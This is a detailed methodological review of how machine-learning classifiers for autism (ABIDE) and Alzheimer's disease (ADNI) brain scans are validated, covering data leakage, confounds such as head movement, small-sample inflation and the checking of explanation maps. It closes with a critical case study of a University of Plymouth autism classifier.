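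Nested cross-validation tests a model on people who were not used to choose its settings. The researchers set aside 20 of the 100 people, divide the other 80 into five groups of 16, and choose the settings by cross-validation within the 80. Only then do they test on the 20. They repeat the process for each outer fold. In *A Framework for Comparison and Interpretation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, Dong and colleagues trained 25 models of each design this way and reported scores for both the validation group, the people used to choose settings, and the test group. On structural scans alone, two of their networks scored 64.0% and 65.7% in validation but 58.7% and 59.1% in the test. Reporting only the validation scores would have overstated accuracy by five to seven percentage points.

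A locked test set is simpler and stricter. Researchers set a group aside at the start and use it once, to test the finished classifier. In *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease*, Wen, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues (2019) set aside 100 ADNI participants with Alzheimer's dementia and 100 healthy ones of similar age and sex. They did all their tuning on the remaining people and didn't use the 200 until the paper had finished peer review. The drawback is that the accuracy estimate is noisier, because it rests on 200 people rather than the whole collection.

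Whichever scheme researchers use, they should fit every step that depends on the data using only the training folds. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* lists these steps as feature selection, normalisation, filling in missing values, resampling and harmonisation, which is a statistical adjustment to remove site effects. In *Identifying Autism-Related Neurobiomarkers Using Hybrid Deep Learning Models* (2025), the researchers held out whole ABIDE sites at a time, calculated the brightness scale from the other sites' images and applied it unchanged to the held-out images. Harmonisation needs particular care because some methods use the diagnosis as an input to avoid erasing the difference between groups. If researchers run such a method on everyone, the test participants' diagnoses influence their data before the model is tested.

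Preprocessing matters in the same way. *SPD-MetaFormer is what you need for small-data brain decoding* (2026) used a version of ABIDE with very fast and very slow signals filtered out and the brain-wide average signal removed. *Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models* (Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues) used a version with neither step. Both choices are defensible, but trying both and keeping the one with the better test score is tuning on the test set. Readers usually can't tell how many versions a team tried.

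### The same person in training and test

Data leakage is most damaging when researchers split the data by image instead of by person. An MRI scan is a stack of slices, and Wen and colleagues took 129 from each person for one of their networks. If researchers assign slices at random, some of each person's slices end up in the training data and others in the test data. Neighbouring slices of one brain look almost the same, so a network can label a test slice by matching it to training slices from the same person. Splitting by visit causes the same problem in ADNI, whose participants return for repeat scans.

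To measure this effect, Wen and colleagues trained the same slice network under both kinds of split to distinguish people with Alzheimer's dementia from healthy people. When they split by slice, balanced accuracy was 100% in all five cross-validation folds but 75% on the locked test set. When they split by person, it was 79% in cross-validation and 76% on the locked set. The leak from splitting by slice inflated the cross-validation estimate by 25 points without improving accuracy on the locked set.

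The same paper includes an audit, now of historical interest, of 32 studies that had applied convolutional networks (neural networks designed for images) to MRI scans in Alzheimer's disease. Leakage was evident in six and possible in ten more, which were described in too little detail to tell. All had passed peer review. One of the doubtful studies reported 99% accuracy, but two other teams that ran its published code both got 82%. Wen and colleagues also describe less obvious ways that leakage can happen. Researchers may create extra training images by altering scans before they divide the data, so that variants of one scan end up in both the training and test sets. Or they may start from a network already trained for a related task on data from some of the people who are now in the test group.

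A newer audit suggests that practice has improved. In *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis*, Young, Gates and colleagues (2025) rated the risk of leakage in 44 studies, 40 of them published between 2020 and 2023.

| Risk of leakage | Studies | Range of accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 27 | 66–90% | 78.5% |
| Moderate | 11 | 85–96% | 91.3% |
| High | 6 | 95–99% | 97.1% |

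The studies used different tasks and kinds of data, including EEG and speech, so leakage can't explain the whole gap. The clearest evidence in the audit comes from a study that split a single dataset both ways and got 94% by slice and 66% by person. Young and colleagues also report that the share of high-risk studies fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023, but only three of the studies date from the earlier period, so the 66.7% is two studies out of three.

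Slice-level splitting is still in use. *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention for automated four-stage classification* includes a table of earlier Alzheimer's work in which eight of the 15 entries used slice-level splits, and the table lists no leakage control for any of those eight. The entries are a selection, so they can't be used to estimate how common slice-level splitting is across the field.

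### Choosing features with everyone's data

Leakage through feature selection is harder to spot. If 100 people are assigned "diagnoses" by coin toss, no scan can predict them. But if researchers test 19,900 connections at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about 1,000 will differ between the two groups by chance. If they select those 1,000 using all 100 people and then run cross-validation, the classifier will score well above 50%, because the people it is tested on influenced which connections were selected. If they instead repeat the selection using only the training data in each fold, accuracy falls back to about 50%.

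Dong and colleagues repeated the selection in every fold. They chose to keep 4,000 connections by comparing cross-validated accuracies, which was a small leak of the same kind unless the comparison left out the test groups. They also found and fixed an information leak in a published graph network, a design that links similar participants. Its inventors had reported 81% accuracy on ABIDE, but in the new comparison it reached around 70%, no better than the other models. Dong and colleagues attributed the gap between the two results to who was included or how the earlier team ran its evaluation.

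Researchers can test whether a classifier does better than chance by shuffling the diagnoses and repeating the whole analysis. *It's the Geometry, Not the Model* (2026) reports an AUC on ABIDE of 0.724 with the true diagnoses, 0.491 with shuffled ones, and 0.535 with random numbers in place of the connections. Something in those scans is therefore associated with the diagnosis, but the test can't identify what it is. Shuffling also breaks any link between the diagnosis and the scanner or how much a person moved, so a classifier that relied entirely on movement would pass.

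### Many teams, one dataset

A field can overfit a dataset even when each team follows the rules. *The diagnosis of ASD with MRI* (Schielen, Pilmeyer and colleagues, 2024) pooled 159 experiments from 134 autism studies, and 88.1% of the experiments used the ABIDE dataset. A team whose model falls short of the best earlier score can change the model, test it again on the same people, and publish once it beats that score. After enough rounds, designs succeed partly because they suit these particular participants. For this reason, *Beyond Anatomy* (2026) does not treat studies that share a test set as independent evaluations.

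A single paper can also overstate accuracy by reporting the best of many scores. In *Reproducible neuroimaging features for diagnosis of autism spectrum disorder with machine learning*, Mellema, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) tried 12 kinds of model on 15 sets of measurements from 915 people. They properly chose the settings by threefold cross-validation and scored the best version of each on held-out people. But their headline AUC of 0.80 is the highest of about 170 such scores, so luck probably raised it somewhat.

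Mellema and colleagues then tested the model on ABIDE I as an external dataset, where it reached 0.86. Their 915 participants came from the autism imaging competition, and Traut and colleagues had drawn the competition's public data from ABIDE. Unless the team removed the people who were in both datasets, the model was tested on some of the people it had been trained on. Such an overlap would produce a higher score on the "external" data than on held-out data.

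The competition's organisers tried to prevent this kind of overfitting by hiding 967 people from the entrants. They still found that models could do well in cross-validation on the public data but fail to generalise. They also forgot to remove 56 people from a Paris hospital who were also in ABIDE, and had to rescore the winning entries without them.

### Movement, age, sex and site

Leakage makes the measured accuracy wrong. Even when the measured accuracy is right, a confound can make the explanation for it wrong, because the classifier separates the two groups by something that merely accompanies the diagnosis.

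Head movement is the main worry in fMRI. A shift of less than a millimetre can disturb the signal across the whole brain. It tends to strengthen correlations between neighbouring regions and weaken those between distant ones. Autistic participants move more in the scanner on average than others, so a classifier could beat chance by detecting movement. Its explanation map might still look convincing, because many early studies of autism also reported weak long-distance connections.

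The usual remedy is to exclude people who move too much. *Reduced causal connectivity in multiple resting-state networks in autism spectrum disorder* used 52 autistic and 52 typical participants from the New York site of ABIDE, with a head-movement limit of 1.5 millimetres or 1.5 degrees. The groups can still differ in how much they move below the limit. The rule also removes the people who find it hardest to lie still, whom a clinic would also have to assess.

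When Dong and colleagues gave their models two measures of movement, along with age, sex, IQ and an image-quality score, accuracy did not improve significantly. This is only mildly reassuring, because the connection data may already contain the information about movement. A stronger test would be to train a classifier on the movement measures alone and compare its accuracy with the full model's.

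The effect of site is easier to estimate. Among the 870 ABIDE participants in that study, guessing "not autistic" every time would be right for 53.7%. A rule that ignored the brain scans and guessed the more common diagnosis at each person's site would be right for 57.6%. Recognising the site could therefore account for only a few of the percentage points between chance and 70%.

Only 144 of the 870 participants were female, so any accuracy estimate for girls and women has a margin of error of more than seven percentage points. In Alzheimer's research, age is the bigger problem. Everyone's brain shrinks with age, so a classifier can score well by detecting age if the patients are older than the controls. Of the 44 studies that Young and colleagues audited, 35 reported no adjustment for age, sex, scanner or any other confounder.

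### Why small samples score high

If a classifier is right for 80 of 100 people in the test set, the standard error of its accuracy is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100, or 0.04. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, about 8 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be between 72% and 88%. With 1,000 people and the same accuracy, the margin is about 2.5 points.

Cross-validation adds its own variation because the score depends on which participants are in which group. *SPD-MetaFormer is what you need for small-data brain decoding* tests each method on ten different splits of the same 1,035 ABIDE participants. One established method averaged 71.2%, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points across the splits. A team that ran only one split could have reported 65% or 78%.

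Published accuracy scores tend to be too high because good results are more likely to be published. Noise alone would make scores too low as often as too high. Suppose 20 teams each test a classifier whose true accuracy is 70%. The best of the 20 results will average about 79% if each team tests 100 people and about 73% if each tests 1,000.

The autism literature fits this pattern. Schielen and colleagues found that smaller studies reported significantly higher accuracy, but they suspect a different cause. Small studies often come from one site, with one scanner and similar participants, which makes the task easier. Single-site experiments had a pooled sensitivity of 79.1% and specificity of 80.0%, compared with 74.7% and 74.2% for multi-site experiments. Both explanations may be true, and the pooled data can't separate them.

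Dong and colleagues describe one team that reached 79% accuracy with 80 people and another that got 60% from a similar analysis of 964 people from 16 ABIDE sites. More data should make a classifier better, and in the autism imaging competition it did. When Traut and colleagues retrained the winning models on increasing numbers of people and scored them on the same hidden group, performance kept rising, and they projected an AUC of 0.83 with 10,000 people. When published accuracy falls as samples grow, the most likely reason is that the small studies' figures were inflated or held only for a narrow group.

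### Two equal models, one apparent winner

Papers usually claim that a new classifier improves on older ones and support the claim with a statistical test. Jafrasteh and colleagues showed that the cross-validation set-up can determine the result of that test.

Researchers trained a simple classifier and made two altered copies, adding a set of small random numbers to the weights of one and subtracting the same numbers from the weights of the other. Neither copy had a built-in advantage, so any difference in their accuracy was due to chance. The researchers compared the copies with a paired t-test, a standard test for differences between matched scores, while varying the number of cross-validation folds from 2 to 50 and the number of times they repeated the whole cross-validation from 1 to 10. They did this for detecting autism on ABIDE, detecting Alzheimer's disease on ADNI, and telling boys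 from girls in a large study of American children.

More folds and more repeats made a "significant" difference more likely. In the children's data, going from one repeat to ten raised the share of significant results by 49 percentage points on average. Fifty folds repeated ten times give 500 scores, and the t-test treats them as independent, although they all come from the same few hundred or thousand people. A corrected version of the test reduced the problem but did not remove it.

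The team then compared five real types of classifier, using four statistical tests and 25 set-ups. On ADNI all five had accuracies between 78% and 80%, yet some combinations of test and set-up still showed a significant difference. A researcher who tried several could pick one that favoured the new model. Jafrasteh and colleagues suggest using tests that depend less on the number of folds, and deciding in advance how large a gain matters, for example five percentage points. Few of the improvements in the ABIDE literature would meet that five-point threshold. Dong and colleagues used paired t-tests, which usually find differences too readily, and found none among their five models.

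### Typical accuracies for autism and MCI

The table shows accuracies on ABIDE for which the split is known. Dong and colleagues collected the earlier results.

| People | Classifier | Split | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 817 | Autoencoder network | 10 folds | 85% |
| 870 | Dong and colleagues' best model | 5 folds, nested | 72.2% |
| 871 | Support vector machine | 10 folds | 67% |
| 871 | Graph network | 10 folds | 70.4% |
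| 871 | Graph network, later version | 10 folds | 81% |
| 964 | Linear classifier | Leave-one-out | 60% |
| 1,035 | Autoencoder network | 10 folds | 70% |
| 1,035 | SPD-MetaFormer | Ten splits by person | 71.8% |

*Multi-Site Classification of Autism Spectrum Disorder Using Spatially Constrained ICA* (2025) lists 24 results, from 58.7% to 83.2%, the highest being its own. Three of them, at 66.7%, 76.8% and 79.2%, come from samples of 403 autistic and 468 typical participants, the same numbers as in the three rows for 871 people above. The results of six methods on what is probably the same group differ by up to 14 points. If the scans were the same, the spread has to come from the methods and how each team tested them. A three-dimensional network that used all 1,112 people in the first ABIDE release reached only 62% to 66%, according to *Assistive tools for classifying neurological disorders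 using fMRI and deep learning*.

The pooled sensitivity of 76.0% and specificity of 75.7% in Schielen and colleagues' analysis are probably too high. When a paper gave several results for one dataset without singling one out, the reviewers took the most accurate. They also calculated their narrow confidence intervals as if the experiments were separate, although most share participants. They had doubts about the methods or reporting of all but two of the 134 studies. About 70% is a better estimate of what a careful internal test on ABIDE gives.

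In ADNI, the easier task is separating people with Alzheimer's dementia from healthy volunteers. On their locked test set, Wen and colleagues' convolutional networks reached a balanced accuracy of 76% to 89%, and a simple linear classifier reached 87% to 88%. Smaller studies can match this accuracy. *Deep learning for Alzheimer's disease* (Shaikh, Jeyabose and Arjunan, 2025) lists a study of 120 participants that reported 88.0% accuracy. The study's published sensitivity, specificity and precision are consistent with a test group of 25 people, of whom the classifier got 22 right. The 95% interval for 22 out of 25 is about 70% to 96%.

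Predicting which people with MCI will progress to Alzheimer's dementia is harder.

| How the researchers tested it on ADNI | Classifier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Locked test set | Convolutional networks | 69–74% (balanced) |
| Locked test set | Linear classifier | 75–76% (balanced) |
| Trained on ADNI's first phase (821 people with MRI), tested on its second (534) | Network using MRI and PET | 75.3% |
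| Earlier studies, no leakage detected | Convolutional networks | 62–80% |
| Earlier studies, leakage possible | Convolutional networks | 73–75% |

The third row comes from Shaikh and colleagues and the rest from Wen and colleagues. The two highest accuracies among the earlier studies, 78% and 80%, came from groups of very unequal size, which inflates plain accuracy. In the ADNI group described earlier, 32% of people with MCI had Alzheimer's disease within three years, so predicting "stable" for everyone would be right 68% of the time. Balanced accuracy is a fairer measure because it would score that strategy at 50%. The best balanced accuracy is about 76%, from the linear classifier rather than the deep networks.

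### Reading a figure above 95%

*Convolutional neural networks in brain disease diagnosis* found that several studies with near-perfect accuracy did not clearly report whether they had split the data by person. In Young and colleagues' audit, no low-risk study scored above 90%, and all scores above 96% came from high-risk studies.

Such figures are also implausible given how autism is diagnosed. Traut and colleagues point out that an accuracy above 95% would equal the reliability of expert clinical assessment, so a classifier using only a scan would agree with the clinic's label about as well as a second expert who had met the person. They doubt one such claim because the whole study included only 92 people. A large sample doesn't guarantee a reliable figure either. *Identification of critical brain regions for autism diagnosis from fMRI data* reports 98.2% on 408 autistic and 476 typical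 participants from ABIDE, while a different method reached 71.1% on a sample with the same numbers of autistic and typical participants.

A very high accuracy can also be correct but come from an easy task, such as distinguishing people with advanced dementia from unusually healthy volunteers. Zahran and colleagues advise against treating accuracies near 99% as clinical accuracy unless the paper reports group balance, data split by patient, an external test group, confidence intervals and a comparison with specialists.

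Until a paper supplies those details, the reader should assume that an accuracy above 95% comes from a flaw in how the classifier was tested. A better estimate of its real accuracy is what careful studies get on the same data, about 70% for autism on ABIDE and about 75% for progression from MCI on ADNI.

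## How explanation maps are made and checked

*Identification of critical brain regions for autism diagnosis from fMRI data*, by a team at the University of Plymouth, reports 98.2% accuracy for autism on ABIDE. It argues from an explanation map that the classifier learned real signs of autism and not quirks of the dataset. The usual checks on a map can reveal that it misdescribes the classifier, but not that the classifier relies on the wrong features.

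### Five ways to make a map

Let x stand for all the numbers that describe one person's scan, xᵢ for one of them (the brightness at a point, or the strength of a connection), and f for the classifier's score. Each method has its own formula for the importance of xᵢ, and most compare the scan with a baseline, an input chosen to represent "no information".

| Method | Importance of an input | Baseline |
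|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | ∂f/∂xᵢ, the change in score per small change in the input | None |
| Integrated Gradients | (xᵢ − bᵢ) × the average gradient on the straight path from b to x | A reference scan b, often all zeros |
| Grad-CAM | Positive part of Σ wₖAₖ, where Aₖ is a grid showing where the network found pattern k and wₖ is the average gradient of the score over that grid | None |
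| SHAP | Average change in score when the input joins the others, over every order of joining | A group of other scans, which supply values for missing inputs |
| Occlusion | Score with the input minus score with it covered | The value that covers it |

Gradient saliency shows which inputs would change the score most if each changed slightly. It can miss an important input. Suppose a score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as a connection strengthens from 0 to 0.3, and then stays at 1. If a person's connection measures 0.6, a slight change does not affect the score, so the gradient is zero even though that connection produced the whole score. Gradients also vary sharply between neighbouring points, which makes the maps speckled. To reduce the speckling, a variant called SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of the scan, each with random noise added.

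Integrated Gradients shows how much each input contributed to the difference between a person's score and the baseline's. In the same example, the gradient is 3.33 for the first half of the path from 0 to 0.6 and zero for the second half. The average is 1.67, and 1.67 × 0.6 = 1, so the method attributes the full score to the connection. But the result depends on the baseline. Zero brightness in a brain scan usually marks a point outside the brain, and zero connection strength everywhere describes an impossible brain in which no two regions work together. A comparison with a typical child would be more useful to a clinician.

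Grad-CAM shows roughly where the evidence for a diagnosis lies. It is designed for convolutional networks, whose last layers produce small grids showing where each learned pattern appears. The map is coarse because software computes it on these grids and then stretches it to the size of the scan. If a grid has seven cells along a brain 175 millimetres long, each cell covers 25 millimetres, which is wider than the hippocampus.

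SHAP is based on a game theory method for dividing a payout fairly among players. Occlusion measures how the score changes when part of the input is covered. The two can give different results when inputs carry the same information. Suppose a classifier's score is 0.2 with neither of two matching connections, and 0.6 with either one or both. Covering one connection leaves the score at 0.6, so occlusion gives each an importance of zero. SHAP averages over the orders in which the connections can be added. The first adds 0.4 and the second adds nothing, so each averages 0.2. Inputs often overlap in this way in brain data, because matching regions in the left and right halves of the brain tend to behave alike.

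Covering part of a scan creates another problem, because a grey patch is unlike anything in the training data and the score may change for that reason alone. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Munroe, da Silva and colleagues, 2024) describes one remedy, the Swap Test, which replaces a patch with the matching patch from another person's scan.

Different explanation methods can contradict each other on the same model. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, trained a network to estimate age from brain scans and compared its maps for people with multiple sclerosis and healthy controls. Two methods gave the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, more importance in the patients. Two others, SmoothGrad and DeepLift, gave them less. Because the model and scans were the same, these results can't both be right, and the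 maps alone don't show which is wrong.

### Randomising the model and training it again

Researchers often skip checks on explanation maps. Munroe and colleagues reviewed 75 neuroimaging studies that used explanation methods with neural networks. In 26, researchers did not validate the maps, and in another 31 they did so only qualitatively, often by comparing the maps with regions named in earlier papers. In the remaining 18, they compared the maps numerically with an outside standard. In 62 of the 75, they did not test whether the maps were stable.

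Researchers can check a map by replacing the network's trained weights with random numbers and drawing the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't have depended on the training. They can also shuffle the diagnoses, train a new network on the shuffled data and compare its map with the original. Munroe and colleagues report that two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, still produced convincing maps after randomisation. These maps may only trace features of the image, such as its edges.

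Passing this test shows that the map depends on the model, but not that the model learned biology. A network that detects head movement also loses that ability when its weights are random.

Another check is to retrain the same design from a different random start. Two runs may be equally accurate but rely on different regions, and the review found evidence of markedly different maps from identically trained models. Data preparation can also change the map. Removing the skull from the image often does so, and in one autism study, dividing the brain more finely or coarsely changed which features came out as important. Munroe and colleagues advise averaging maps over several runs and folds.

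Researchers can also compare maps from different datasets. One team trained the same kind of network on ADNI and on its own Alzheimer's scans, and the two sets of maps had a correlation of 0.59. The maps were similar, but they shared only about 35% of their variation (0.59 squared).

A model that predicts well can still produce a poor map. In *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding Using Deep Neural Networks*, McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2023) planted informative spots in artificial brain images, then measured how closely each map matched them. Map quality varied widely between methods whose models predicted about equally well. They found the same in real fMRI scans of people doing different tasks. Training the models on slightly corrupted inputs improved the maps without making the predictions worse.

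### Remove and Retrain

Remove and Retrain (ROAR) tests a ranking of inputs by deleting the ones at the top. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced it for photographs. The steps are:

1. Train a model, then use the explanation method to rank the inputs of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top share, for example 10%, with an uninformative value such as the average colour.
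3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training several times, because each run gives a slightly different result.
5. Do the same with inputs chosen at random, then repeat everything for larger shares.

If the ranking is good, accuracy falls faster than it does after random deletion.

Retraining makes the test slow, but Hooker and colleagues showed why it is needed. Their model labelled 76.68% of test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, accuracy fell to 0.5% without retraining and to 63.53% with it. Most of the drop without retraining came from showing the model a kind of image it had never seen.

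Several popular methods did badly when this test was run on photographs. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all ranked pixels worse than chance, and ordinary SmoothGrad was no better. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that squares the noisy gradients and one that measures their variance, did far better than chance.

If several inputs carry the same information, accuracy in a ROAR test may not fall until all of them are removed. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) showed in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that the score also depends on the shape of the deleted area. On a set of bird photographs, accuracy was 71% when they deleted half of each image as scattered random pixels, but 28% when they deleted half as one random rectangle. Neither deletion used any information about the model. Blurring an explanation map can't add information about the model either, yet when they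 blurred maps from real explanation methods, ROAR scores improved in 76 of 81 comparisons.

Song and colleagues also give a small mathematical example in which the correct label always equals the first of two measurements and the second is irrelevant. A faithful map marks whichever measurement a given model uses, which may be the irrelevant one. A fake map that always marks the first measurement contains no information about the model, but it gets a better ROAR score because deleting that measurement always destroys the information about the label.

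ROAR therefore measures how much the deleted inputs help predict the label in this dataset, and a confound can help a great deal. Suppose autistic participants move more in the scanner, movement alters 50 connections, and a classifier reaches 70% accuracy by using them. A map that lists those 50 will pass, because deleting them and retraining lowers accuracy towards 50%, whereas deleting 50 random connections barely lowers it. A classifier that used 50 connections truly altered by autism would produce the same curve. ROAR cannot distinguish the two cases because the new model is trained and tested on people with the same link between movement and diagnosis.

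An explanation map can also pass a deletion test because of data leakage. If researchers chose the connections using the test participants' diagnoses, those connections help predict the test labels, and deleting the most predictive ones lowers accuracy.

### Brain scans with a known answer

Testing a map properly requires knowing which parts of the scan the model used. Siegel and colleagues designed such a test using structural scans of 45,760 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. For a chosen region, such as the caudate nucleus deep in the brain, they took a measurement and subtracted everything that other brain measurements could predict. What remained depended almost entirely on that region. They then trained a network to estimate this remainder from the whole scan. The network's predictions became useless when they blanked out the region, so any part of a map that fell outside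 the region was an error.

To make the task more like a diagnosis, the researchers then invented two diseases, each defined by a high value in one region and a low value in another, and trained networks to recognise them. Accuracy was 80% to 83%, but guessing "healthy" every time would be right about 75% of the time, because about three in four people were "healthy". Another network estimated the total amount of white matter damage, and the researchers compared its maps with each person's actual lesions.

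Grad-CAM often failed to put the correct region among its top three. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network layer by layer, highlighted large areas unrelated to the task, especially near high-contrast boundaries such as the edges of the ventricles. Grad-CAM and LRP were the two most common methods in the neuroimaging studies that Siegel and colleagues surveyed. SmoothGrad was consistently accurate. When they ran the same software on ordinary photographs, Grad-CAM and LRP did well and SmoothGrad did less well.

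A method's record on photographs is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform on brain scans. The ROAR result against SmoothGrad came from photographs, so it is weaker evidence against using SmoothGrad on brain scans. But Siegel and colleagues tested only structural scans and mainly one type of network, so their ranking may not hold for the connection tables that most autism classifiers use.

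Repeated scans of the same patients provide another reference for checking explanation maps. In ADNI, researchers can subtract a person's early scan from one taken after Alzheimer's disease has developed, and compare the difference with the map. Munroe and colleagues report that networks trained to redraw a patient's scan as a healthy one matched these differences much better than Grad-CAM-type methods, Guided Backpropagation or Integrated Gradients. This check is useful for dementia, where tissue shrinks over a few years, but not for autism, where there is no scan from before the condition to subtract.

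Siegel and colleagues warn that even an accurate map can mislead. If the model uses a scanner effect, the map will highlight it. They cite an estimate that up to half of explanations in real-world settings may reflect such spurious links. A map can also highlight a healthy region that the model uses to correct for something else. For example, a classifier might use overall brain size to judge whether a person's hippocampus is small relative to the rest of the brain, and the map would mark tissue the disease has not affected.

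### The University of Plymouth autism study

The Plymouth study began as Suryansh Vidya's final-year undergraduate project in computer science. The team described it in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable AI for Autism Diagnosis* (Vidya, Gupta and colleagues), and published it in *eClinicalMedicine* in September 2025. The study aimed to fill three gaps in earlier research. Accurate autism classifiers rarely came with explanations, and nobody had systematically compared explanation methods on fMRI connections. Studies that offered explanations had low accuracy or small samples, relied on a single method, or did not check the brain regions they identified against earlier neuroscience.

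The scans came from ABIDE I. The team divided each brain into 116 regions, which gives 6,670 connections per person, then cut these to 1,000 using recursive feature elimination. This method trains a simple classifier on the diagnoses, discards the connections with the least influence, and repeats until 1,000 remain.

The main model was a stacked sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and learns to rebuild the input from them, and a sparse one is trained to keep most of its units inactive for any one person. The team trained two sparse autoencoders in sequence, without using diagnoses, to compress the 1,000 connections to 500 numbers and then to 100. A final layer turned the 100 numbers into a probability of autism, and the team adjusted the whole network using the diagnoses.

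The team used five-fold cross-validation, with 64% of people for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing in each round. Each person contributed a single row of connections, so no one could be in both the training and test data. The team reports no split by site, so the test participants presumably came from the same scanners as the training participants. Shared scanners can't account for the 98.2% accuracy, because guessing the more common diagnosis at each of the 17 sites would be right for only 499 of 884 people, or 56%.

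The article describes the cut from 6,670 connections to 1,000 as part of preparing the data, before it describes the split. It doesn't state whether the team repeated the cut inside each fold. If they ran it once on everyone, the test participants' diagnoses helped to choose the connections, which would inflate the accuracy. The size of the gain is a reason for suspicion, since the article reports that deep networks given all the connections had peaked at 66.8%. The team's public code could show which they did.

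Rerunning the analysis with shuffled diagnoses, including the selection step, could also settle the question, since accuracy should then fall to about 50%. The authors report no such test, although training, cross-validation and ROAR together took only about two hours on a desktop computer.

Accuracy rose from 91% to 98.2% after the team excluded anyone whose head moved more than 0.2 millimetres on average between consecutive brain images. The preprint describes the sample before this exclusion, so readers can easily work out how the sample's make-up changed.

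| | Autistic | Typical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 539 | 573 | 1,112 |
| After the filter | 408 | 476 | 884 |
| Removed | 131 (24%) | 97 (17%) | 228 (21%) |

The filter removed a larger share of the autistic participants, so the 98.2% describes autistic people who can keep unusually still.

If the unfiltered run used all 1,112 people, the model made about 100 errors before the filter and about 16 after it. The paper attributes the gain to its autoencoder's difficulty rebuilding scans with a lot of movement, which may be right. Leakage would also produce a gain, because a smaller sample is easier to separate by chance when researchers select connections using everyone's diagnoses. Removing 228 people at random instead would help distinguish these explanations. The paper also reports no classifier trained on movement alone, which would show how much diagnostic information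 movement still carried below the 0.2-millimetre limit.

The team used ROAR to compare seven explanation methods: Integrated Gradients, DeepLift, DeepLiftShap, GradientShap, SHAP, Guided Backpropagation and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. For each method, the team set the top-ranked connections to zero at 13 levels, from 1% to 99% of connections, and retrained the classifier each time. Accuracy fell most steeply with Integrated Gradients, so the team considered it the most reliable. LIME did little better than random deletion.

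The Plymouth researchers contrast this with the original ROAR study by Hooker and colleagues, in which Integrated Gradients did badly on photographs. They also say that LIME did well in that study, but Hooker and colleagues did not test LIME. The broader point, that researchers should test explanation methods on the kind of data they will explain, agrees with Siegel and colleagues' findings. The Plymouth comparison is useful evidence about how the seven methods rank connections for this network, but it could not test the network itself, and it started from the 1,000 connections that the selection had already kept.

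The team counted how often each brain region appeared among the most important connections. The calcarine sulcus, which contains the primary visual cortex, ranked first with three methods of processing the scans. The neighbouring cuneus and the angular gyrus, which has a role in language, also ranked highly with all three. A fourth method gave lower accuracy, 93.1% against 97.2% to 98.2% for the other three, and the team left it out of the region analysis.

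The paper treats agreement across the three versions as a sign of robustness. The agreement shows that the ranking doesn't depend on one set of processing choices. But all three versions started from the same recordings of the same people, so any difference between the groups in movement, recruitment or scanning could remain in all three.

The team compared the regions it identified with independent work on autism, including a study of gene activity in brain tissue, research on motion perception and a twin study of connections to the cuneus. It concluded that the model had captured "genuine neurobiological ASD markers rather than overfitting to dataset artifacts". It also suggested that the visual regions may be a signature present across the autism spectrum, because accuracy was high in a group with varied symptom scores. However, its map describes the group as a whole, and the team left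 maps for individual scans to future work.

The team used no dataset outside ABIDE I. In the preprint, they called testing on external data a near-future aim, and in the journal article they still list it as essential, along with testing on new clinical patients. They call their findings preliminary until others have tested them in more representative groups. They note that 85.2% of the participants were male and that the model only separates autistic people from typical volunteers, not from people with other developmental conditions.

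The University of Plymouth was more hopeful in its announcement, saying the model could help prioritise assessments once further validated. It also described a probability score for each person, but the article reports accuracy, sensitivity, specificity, precision and a combined score, but no measure of calibration. In the announcement, Rohit Shankar, a professor of neuropsychiatry and co-author, called the models "early prototypes which require further validation and research".

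### The group's second model

In *From Predictions to Explanations*, Gupta, Aly and colleagues (2025) at Plymouth started with a compact image-recognition network trained on ordinary photographs. They adapted one copy to ABIDE, then used it to guide the training of a second copy on scans of 359 autistic and 359 typical young people from the Healthy Brain Network, a New York research collection. The best version reached 76.62% accuracy, with a sensitivity of 86.48% and a specificity of 66.75%, so it wrongly classified about a third of typical participants as autistic.

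They don't describe how they divided people between training and testing. The second dataset was not an external test either, because the model was trained on it.

The two Plymouth papers compare their autism classification results with very different sets of earlier results. The first sets its 98.2% beside results of 83.5% to 97.8%. The second presents its 76.62% as an advance on results of 60% to 70.22%, and its table leaves out the group's own 98.2%. Someone who read only one of the papers would get a quite different idea of what is normal depending on which one they read.

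Gupta and colleagues drew maps with gradient saliency, Grad-CAM and SHAP. All three marked the calcarine sulcus and the cuneus, and pairs of methods agreed on other regions, such as the insula. Three methods are better than one, but all three explained the same network, so their agreement can't show whether that network relied on features of autism or on a confound. Gupta and colleagues also cite the first Plymouth study, among other findings, to support their choice of regions. The two teams overlap and both trained their models on ABIDE, so this is much weaker support than a match from an unrelated group with its own scans.

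## Whether agreement with earlier neuroscience is evidence for a classifier

Researchers who publish an explanation map usually compare it with earlier studies of the condition, and many treat a match as a form of validation. Munroe and colleagues call such a match "biological validity". The Plymouth team relied on it to conclude that their autism classifier had found genuine markers. Other teams have reported similar matches for classifiers that misclassify a third of the people they test.

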